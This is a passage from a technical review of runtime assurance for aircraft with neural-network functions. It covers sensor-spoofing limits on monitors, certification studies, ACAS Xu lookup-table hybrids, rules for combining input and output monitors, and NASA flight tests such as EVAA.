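Al-Eryani worked out, for mobile phone networks, when a monitor can still determine whether a system is safe after someone has corrupted its measurements. The same reasoning applies to aircraft. Suppose a drone has two position receivers, and an attacker may control either of them. The first receiver places the drone 100 metres from a boundary and the second places it 20 metres away. These readings would be the same whether the drone was 100 metres away with the second receiver corrupted or 20 metres away with the first corrupted.

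No monitor that uses only these readings can distinguish the two cases, however good its software is. Such a monitor can't evaluate the switching condition the designers defined, so it may leave the network in control during a real danger or interrupt a safe flight by handing over control.

A third receiver solves the problem if the attacker controls only one, because the other two will agree. In general, to withstand an attacker who controls q measurements, the monitor must be able to work out what it needs without any 2q of them. With three receivers, one of them compromised, q is 1, so any single receiver must be enough on its own. Al-Eryani proves the full result for measurements without noise, but the impossibility when this condition fails holds with noise too.

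Two things make this requirement easier to meet. The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety limit the aircraft is on, so it may not need the complete state. And if the sensors that the attacker can't influence are enough to determine this, the monitor can tolerate corruption of all the others. One well-protected sensor can therefore be more useful to a designer than several exposed ones.

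If the readings remain ambiguous, the monitor can be set to use the worst position that fits them, which in the example is 20 metres from the boundary. This preserves safety as long as the backup can handle that position, but it lets an attacker force unnecessary handovers. An input monitor is also open to attack, since someone who controls the camera's data could supply a familiar-looking image.

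Aviation already has rules for confirming one source with another. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a monitor for air taxis that have to avoid other traffic. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio over a system called ADS-B. The positions are precise, but someone could broadcast a false one, so the monitor compares each position with a reading from a second sensor. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, and the difference in direction is also limited. The system must repeat the check every ten seconds. The air taxi may manoeuvre automatically only around aircraft whose positions pass.

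This monitor checks incoming data by comparing two measurements of the same aircraft, using tolerances that engineers calculated from the equipment's errors. It therefore has little in common with a novelty detector, and it provides direct evidence for the output argument's premise about the aircraft's state.

### A cheap autopilot with a certified monitor

The FAA's interest in RTA began with small aircraft. More than 40% of their fatal accidents involve loss of control, and a simple autopilot could prevent many of these. But installing even an older type on a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, partly because of certification. In their report for the FAA, Skoog and Hook therefore paired a cheap uncertified autopilot with the certified monitor and pilot backup described earlier.

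They sketched an assurance case with four claims:

- The pilot is trained to take responsibility for the aircraft.
- Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and can disengage it at any time.
- The monitor prevents the autopilot from operating outside the safe region.
- The monitor disconnects the autopilot early enough for the pilot to recover.

The evidence concerns the pilot, the monitor and the aircraft's safe region, and none of it comes from the autopilot's code. But elsewhere in the report, Skoog and Hook advise against treating the autopilot as a complete black box, and write that the case would be better with some evidence that the autopilot works in at least part of the flight envelope.

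In a first trial, researchers gave a small drone's autopilot deliberately unreliable position data. A monitor looked for sudden jumps in the position and handed control to a human pilot when it found one. This happened several times on each flight, and sometimes it was unclear who was flying. The researchers concluded that the alert must be prompt and forceful.

The trial showed that such a system could be tested in flight, but not that it was safe enough to certify. Skoog and Hook call their findings a first step. They ask for a model of how pilots react, further work on certifying the monitor and switch, and a large amount of flight and simulation data for certifiers to assess. They also suggest that the safety case may be the most important part of the design.

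### An air taxi with a less certain backup

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study funded by NASA and the FAA, examined the cost of the approach. The team designed flight and propulsion controls for a hypothetical electric air taxi based on an Uber concept. In their design, an automatic landing function had a low assurance level, while the monitor, the switch and a simpler control mode had a high one.

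They then counted the development activities needed for the same level of confidence with and without RTA:

| Activities | Conventional approach | RTA |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and system level | 110 | 110 |
| Software | 880 | 848 |
| Software, under stricter certification criteria | 1,024 | 983 |

RTA reduced the software activities by only about 4%. The reduction was larger for later updates, because developers could change the landing function without verifying the monitor again. In one hypothetical case, this reduced the activities for an update by up to a factor of seven. For a network that developers expect to retrain often, that could matter more than the work required for the first version.

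The small initial saving of 32 software activities may not be real. Peterson and colleagues caution that their counts could change with the development plan, and that working out the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort. They recommend further study of how large that effort is and how to show that the boundaries are right. A few weeks of extra work on the boundaries could easily cancel out the saving.

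The backup is a bigger problem. If the automatic landing function misbehaves, the simpler mode takes over, and that mode is designed for a highly trained pilot. But the companies planned to move to pilots with minimal training, for whom manual control would no longer be a safe backup. Peterson and colleagues suggest using the early flights to collect data on the automatic function, which could help if the company later certifies it as the primary system for less experienced pilots. RTA would then only postpone the need to certify that function.

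Neither study tested a neural network in flight. Both support the general structure of the output argument, but they did not cover the most difficult cases for learned functions, especially perception.

### How much assurance does the network still need?

NASA and ASTM give different answers. ASTM intends F3269 for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, and presents RTA as an alternative to design-time assurance, which relies on evidence gathered before flight. Cofer similarly says that the network in the Collins architecture may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety.

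NASA's 2023 recommendations, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, allow a monitor to observe the network's inputs, its outputs, its internal computation or all three, whereas F3269 requires the monitor to watch outputs or behaviour. Under the recommendations, developers must still assure the network itself, on the grounds that they have to demonstrate the safety of the whole system and that assuring the network adds protection against dangerous interactions between the system's parts.

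The two positions are closer than they appear, because F3269 also advises designers not to use RTA to make up for a poor complex function. NASA's recommendations point out that deciding whether a function is poor requires assurance objectives. F3269 largely leaves open how to decide this.

The rate at which the network needs rescuing gives another reason to care about its quality. If the target is one accident in a billion hours, the monitor and backup have to be more reliable when the network calls on them more often:

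| How often the network needs rescuing | How often the monitor and backup may fail |
|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 100,000 rescues |
| Once in 100 hours | Once in 10 million rescues |
| Once an hour | Once in a billion rescues |

The proof behind the output argument holds however many rescues occur, but each rescue depends on sensors and actuators that sometimes fail. Developers therefore still need some evidence that the network rarely needs rescuing. About 300 hours of representative flight without a rescue would give them 95% confidence that it needs rescuing less than once in 100 hours. A test programme of that length is feasible, unlike the earlier figure of three billion hours.

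Independence matters for the same reason. NASA recommends that conditions that make the network fail not disable the monitor or the backup. A position monitor that uses GPS can meet this recommendation when fog obscures a camera's view. NASA also allows monitoring of the computation, but a model monitor will have difficulty meeting the recommendation because it depends on the network's internal values.

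Fenn and colleagues are less optimistic about current certification practice. If the monitor and backup must be at level A, they list three conditions:

- The developers must assure the network to at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect all the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think isolation between the components could satisfy the condition on monitor failure, but doubt whether anyone can meet the other two. They also warn that a designer can take credit for the reduction from A to C only once. If the safety assessment has already lowered the level because the aircraft has a second, independent system, RTA can't lower it again. Ganesh Pai co-wrote both this paper and NASA's recommendations, so the two documents' agreement on the need to assure the network is not independent support.

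The doubt about detection seems too strong for a learned controller, because an output monitor only has to detect failures that threaten the bounds. It can ignore a clumsy turn that leaves the drone recoverable. The doubt is justified for learned perception, because a plausible but wrong position can threaten the bounds and still pass the monitor.

The draft guidance from SAE International and EUROCAE may eventually provide a route to level C, though not for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues note that, either way, most of the certification burden moves to the monitor and decision logic.

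Designers can lose this benefit by drawing the boundary of the network in the wrong place. Suppose the same software cleans up the sensor data for both the network and the monitor. If designers count that software as part of the complex function, the monitor depends on unassured software. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the developers would then have to assure the complex function to the monitor's level, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

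### The exception: collision avoidance

An input-side argument can be strong if the network has only a few inputs. The best-known example is the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its horizontal logic uses the distance to another aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. It recommends either no action or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

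Engineers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) report in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that each table covers nearly 90 million situations, with one table for each of the five possible previous advisories. Together the tables take up several gigabytes, too much for typical avionics, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate them.

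The networks sometimes give different advice from the tables. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of neural networks, notes that 1.5 million simulated encounters can't rule out faulty behaviour. But unlike an image classifier, these networks have a complete specification, because the table gives the right answer for every situation in it.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a hybrid design that Damour and colleagues published in 2021. It works as follows:

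1. Engineers divide the possible inputs into boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles.
2. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network's advice always agrees with the table.
3. If the tool can't prove this, engineers keep the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, the system checks whether the current situation is in one of the stored boxes. If it is, the system uses the table. Otherwise it uses the network.

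Engineers can now check all three input-side premises. The system looks up whether data belong to a verified region instead of judging whether they are familiar. Proofs show that the network agrees with the table in that region, and the table is the backup everywhere else.

The 2021 study covered a restricted case, with fixed speeds and no vertical separation between the aircraft. It had 304,000 boxes. The two best networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the stored parts of the table took up no more than 162 kilobytes.

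Christensen and colleagues used a simpler check, running the networks on every point in the table and storing each point where the answer was wrong. They did this for two simplified open-source systems. The networks were right on 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the stored corrections, the horizontal system took up about 5 megabytes and the vertical one about 223. A less accurate network would need more corrections, but the corrected system would be no less correct on the table's points.

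They argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives by construction. For example, EASA asks developers to estimate how well a network will perform on data outside its training set, and such estimates are usually too loose to be useful. Here the developers have checked every point, so they don't need an estimate.

The guarantee applies only to the grid. A real aircraft's distance can fall between two grid points, so the system first rounds its measurements to the nearest point. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had proposed the same approach, which ensures that the network receives only inputs that engineers have tested. But the advice for the nearest point may still be wrong for the aircraft's actual position. The boxes in the 2021 design avoid this gap because the proof covers everything inside them.

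Size is another limitation. Each part of the simplified horizontal system has 53,792 points, while Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Its corrections could therefore take up far more memory.

A network can also agree well with the tables on average but poorly in the situations that matter most. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks, which agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations that needed no action but in only 57% to 70% of those that needed a manoeuvre. The hybrid would correct these mistakes, but its table would have to store many of the most important situations.

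They suggest replacing the network with a binary decision diagram, which stores a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and merges the parts that repeat. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advice. However, the diagram keeps only the final recommendation, not the scores for the alternatives, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several other aircraft. For a single intruder, it seems a better solution than a network with corrections.

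Fenn and colleagues raise the related objection that the hybrid saves memory but doesn't make the aircraft safer than the full table would. The network, the table and the check between them all contribute directly to the advice, so all of them need the full assurance level, whereas ordinary RTA allows a lower level for the network.

Exact agreement with the table also doesn't prove safety. Boniol and colleagues checked the original tables against ten properties that researchers had proposed for the networks, and found that some tables violated several of them. Either the properties were wrong or the tables contain some questionable advice, which the hybrid would reproduce.

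The method can't extend to camera images. An image of only 64 pixels, each either black or white, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible versions, 200 billion times the number of situations in an ACAS Xu table. There is also no table that gives the right answer for each image, so engineers would have nothing to check the network against.

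## Can the two be combined, and which should be allowed to trigger the switch?

Designers can combine input and output monitors. For a learned controller, the output monitor should be able to trigger the switch, while the input monitor should usually have a smaller role, such as slowing the aircraft or delaying the network's return to control. If either monitor can trigger the switch, the system catches more dangers but also makes many more needless switches. A needless switch matters little if the backup is a hover, but can be dangerous if it is a forced landing.

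Learned perception can be an exception. If the camera is the only source of the aircraft's position, the input monitor may need authority to trigger the switch, although it will still miss errors on images that look familiar.

### Four roles for an input monitor

Suppose an output monitor already checks the delivery drone's distance from the town, and the designer adds an input monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images. The new monitor could have any of four roles.

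| Role of the input monitor | If it rejects a good image | If it accepts a bad image |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the backup | The backup takes over needlessly | The network stays in control unless the output monitor intervenes |
| Slow the drone or widen its margins | The flight takes longer | The drone keeps its normal speed and margins |
| Allow the network to resume control | The backup flies for longer than necessary | The network resumes too early, and the output monitor may have to intervene again |
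| Record only | Developers investigate a false alarm | Developers don't learn about a problem |

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* lets its image detector trigger the fallback on its own, because the safety guarantee requires perception to be reliable until the fallback starts. The detector checks images repeatedly during a run, and a single alarm ends normal operation, so the paper adapts a calibration method designed for single predictions to cover a whole run.

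Slowing down is a milder response, and it shortens the drone's stopping distance. If a false alarm halves the drone's speed for 30 seconds, the parcel arrives 15 seconds late. An aeroplane can't slow down as much because it must stay above its stall speed.

An alarm from the input monitor can also widen the drone's margins. Suppose a trigger threshold 80 metres from the town is enough for the output-side proof, and an alarm moves it out to 120 metres. A false alarm may make the drone turn back early, while a missed one leaves the threshold at 80 metres, where the proof still holds. Letting the drone come within 60 metres whenever the images look familiar would be a mistake, because the proof would then depend on the input monitor being right.

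The Collins taxiing system used its confidence monitor only to decide when to resume normal operation. That works well for an aircraft stopped on the ground, but a hovering drone will eventually run out of battery while it waits for familiar images.

A monitor that only records can't endanger the flight. Developers can also use its records to see how often it would have intervened and whether anything went wrong afterwards, which they need to know before giving it more authority.

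### Switching on either alarm, or only on both

Suppose the output monitor misses 10% of dangerous flights and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. The input monitor misses 20% and raises a false alarm on 5%. If their mistakes are independent, the designer can multiply the probabilities to find how often both monitors miss a dangerous flight or both raise a false alarm on an ordinary one.

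| Rule for switching | Dangerous flights missed | Ordinary flights interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Output monitor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Input monitor alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either monitor | 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = about 6% |
| Both monitors | 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% |

The percentages alone don't show which rule is safest, because ordinary flights are much more common than dangerous ones. If one flight in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 flights include 100 dangerous ones. The output monitor alone misses ten of these and needlessly interrupts 999 ordinary flights. Switching on either alarm reduces the misses to two but raises the needless switches to 5,944. Adding the input monitor prevents eight accidents but causes 4,945 more needless switches, or about 618 for each accident prevented.

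Whether this is worthwhile depends on the backup. The next table counts every missed danger as an accident and adds the accidents that needless switches would cause. The accident risks for the three backups are illustrative.

| Backup | Chance that a needless switch causes an accident | Output monitor alone | Either monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 1 in 100,000 | 10 accidents | 2 | 28 |
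| Forced landing | 1 in 100 | 20 | 61 | 28 |
| Flight termination | 1 in 10 | 110 | 596 | 33 |

When the backup is a hover, it is best to switch to it if either monitor raises an alarm. When the backup is a forced landing, it is better to let the output monitor alone trigger the switch. When the backup is flight termination, the designer should require both alarms, because using the output monitor alone would cause more accidents than the 100 expected with no monitor.

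Where a false alarm happens also matters. In the German cargo drone example, crossing a geofence ends the flight. Designers know where the geofence is, so they can check in advance what is on the ground nearby. An image monitor could raise a false alarm anywhere on the route, including over a road or a school. If it can trigger a forced landing, designers have to consider the ground under the whole route.

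With three monitors, designers can also use a majority vote, which Nagarajan and colleagues suggest as one use for multiple monitors. If each monitor independently misses 10% of dangers and has a 5% false-alarm rate, requiring two alarms out of three reduces misses to 2.8% and false alarms to about 0.7%. Both rates improve only if the monitors don't usually make the same mistakes.

### Why two monitors often fail together

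Two monitors that use the same camera will often make the same mistakes. Suppose glare blinds both of them on 8% of dangerous flights, and their other misses are independent. The output monitor still misses 10% of dangerous flights overall and the input monitor 20%, but about 8.3% are missed by both, compared with 2% if all their misses were independent. If the input monitor missed every danger that the output monitor missed, adding it would not prevent any more accidents.

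False alarms can coincide too. If the input monitor gave a false alarm every time the output monitor did, requiring both alarms to trigger the switch would interrupt 1% of ordinary flights, 20 times the rate calculated for independent monitors.

Giving the monitors different input data usually helps more than giving them different methods, because two monitors with very different methods can both fail if dirt covers the lens they share. An output monitor that gets the drone's position from GPS would keep working. Even then, a power failure or a fault in a shared computer could disable both.

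Two monitors can also catch more errors together than they would if their misses were independent, provided one tends to catch what the other misses. For example, fog might cause a wrong but plausible position estimate that an output monitor misses, while an image monitor detects the fog. Designers have to test the monitors together to find out how well they combine. In the runway experiment described earlier, three monitors together caught slightly fewer errors than independent ones would have.

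### Choosing one response

Two monitors may trigger different backups. If one backup would steer the drone left of a tower and the other would steer it right, averaging their commands could send it into the tower. F3269 therefore requires the Safety Monitor to select exactly one source at a time.

With more than one monitor, an arbitrator has to evaluate each recommendation and choose the backup. ASTM suggests, but doesn't require, choosing the backup with the lowest-risk outcome. For instance, if an unfamiliar image appears while the drone is above a crowd, continuing to a clear area may be less risky than landing at once.

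The working group put arbitration in the Safety Monitor so that the switch would receive one unambiguous instruction. Nagarajan and colleagues accept that other designers may prefer to put it in the switch. They also call for more research on how to arbitrate between several monitors and recovery functions.

Some robotics researchers use large AI models to choose the response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes AESOP, which detects unfamiliar situations and then uses a language model to select a fallback. Another system, FORTRESS, generates new fallbacks while the robot is operating. Under F3269, an AI model that chose the backup would be performing the arbitrator's function, so it would need the same assurance as the rest of the Safety Monitor.

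### NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center developed the best-known multi-monitor design, the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), from its work on the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Mark Skoog, who led the project, says in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that one monitor covering every hazard could become as hard to certify as an AI system. EVAA therefore uses separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and other hazards.

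Each monitor calculates what would happen if it did not get control. A function called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor that predicts the worst consequence. Regulators or other authorities can set the weights for these consequences. In NASA's own rules, human safety comes before property, and property before the mission.

Suppose a drone is flying between the ground and a piloted aircraft. The traffic monitor requests a descent and the ground monitor requests a climb. Hitting the aircraft could kill people, while hitting the ground would probably destroy only the drone, so the traffic monitor gets control. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the system may allow the loss of an uncrewed aircraft to protect a piloted one.

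A novelty detector would be hard to fit into this scheme. A ground monitor can predict that the aircraft will crash if it stays on its present path, but an unfamiliar image may lead to a crash or to nothing. If designers assigned every unfamiliar image a high consequence, the detector could override a monitor that had found a real danger. With a low consequence, the detector would rarely get control when another monitor raised an alarm.

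Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe two other changes to the standard design:

- **A split backup.** A monitor requests a type of manoeuvre, and a separate component called a coupler translates the request into commands for an existing autopilot. Designers can then move the monitors to another aircraft by changing the coupler.
- **A second switch.** This deals with what to do when checks on the data or the system's health find a problem. It also lets the safety monitors keep working in an emergency. For example, a forced-landing function could choose a new route while the ground monitor still prevented a collision on the way.

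The second switch lets data checks affect the flight without competing directly with the collision monitors. These checks cover system health and data consistency, so they are closer to F3269's Input Manager than to novelty detection.

The monitors are not completely independent. Skoog said in 2021 that the latest version used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and restricted airspace. This makes the software smaller and easier to extend, but a bug in the shared code could affect several monitors at once.

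Flight tests on a small drone began in May 2017, with a first phase meant to show how the monitors interacted without being integrated with one another. In one flight described in Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, which included a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, control passed between functions for following waypoints, staying inside the geofence and avoiding the ground. This showed that the system could resolve conflicts in flight, but Skoog gives no rates for missed dangers or needless switches.

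The pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests of the later version. In simulators, according to NASA, it avoided mid-air collisions at a far higher rate than would have been required by the standards then being considered for small drones. Its forced-landing function did at least as well as a human pilot flying by line of sight in rural and wilderness areas. Those results provide little evidence about forced landings in a city, where a needless one would be most dangerous.

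NASA later used EVAA as the software framework for tests on two different Sikorsky helicopters. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the campaign ran from March 2022 to October 2023 and included planned conflicts between the two aircraft. The automation caused oscillations in some early flights. The campaign showed that the framework could run several algorithms on different aircraft, but it was mainly meant to test route planning and traffic avoidance.

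Skoog now works with the defence company Shield AI on a similar system designed to comply with the 2021 edition of F3269. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, gives the company's account of a November 2025 test on a light aircraft. With traffic to the right and terrain also in the way, the combined monitors led to a climbing left turn that avoided both. The test is a useful example of two output monitors working together, but a few planned encounters can't show how often they would fail.

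### NASA's small-drone tests

NASA's Langley Research Center used a drone with eight motors to test automated responses to several hazards. Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe two series of flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, which ended in October 2023, it could command the autopilot.

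The team used virtual buildings and crowds so that mistakes would not hurt anyone. If several hazards occurred at once, the system chose the highest-priority response.

| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation or low battery | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost control link | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |

The system also estimated where the drone would fall if it lost control and how many people it might hurt. Depending on the risk, the drone could continue, go to an assigned landing place or land immediately.

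The satellite check is an input monitor with full authority to trigger the switch. It treated reception as failed at preset thresholds of six satellites and a horizontal uncertainty of 10 metres. Unlike a novelty score, these measurements relate directly to whether the drone can determine its position, so the check's authority is easier to justify.

Input checks also helped determine when the drone could return to its flight plan. The autopilot had to report healthy navigation and speed data and have a valid route, and the pilot had to give permission. But in the tests, the pilot took over after each response and guided the drone past the hazard, so they did not show whether the system could safely complete a recovery and hand control back by itself.

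On flight 97, the drone was over a dense virtual crowd and between two virtual buildings. One function recommended hovering because of the buildings, while another recommended landing immediately because of the risk to the crowd. The system followed its fixed order of urgency and chose to land, and the drone began to descend before the pilot took over. The test confirmed that the arbitration worked as designed, but a fixed order doesn't always select the lowest-risk outcome. With a real crowd below, an immediate landing could have caused the injuries it was meant to prevent.

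A different problem arose on Flight 115, when the radio link to the ground station weakened briefly and the autopilot's own failsafe, rather than NASA's arbitrator, sent the drone towards a landing place. The pilot made the drone hover, waited about a minute for the signal to recover, and then resumed the flight. A system that landed at every brief dropout would have ended this flight unnecessarily.

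Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost immediately to nearly all of the system's commands. But the autopilot, which was the unassured function, still had to carry out the landing or hover. They acknowledge that a full RTA system would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft. In their next tests, they planned to examine how to coordinate the system with other autonomous decision-making functions, such as automatic traffic avoidance.
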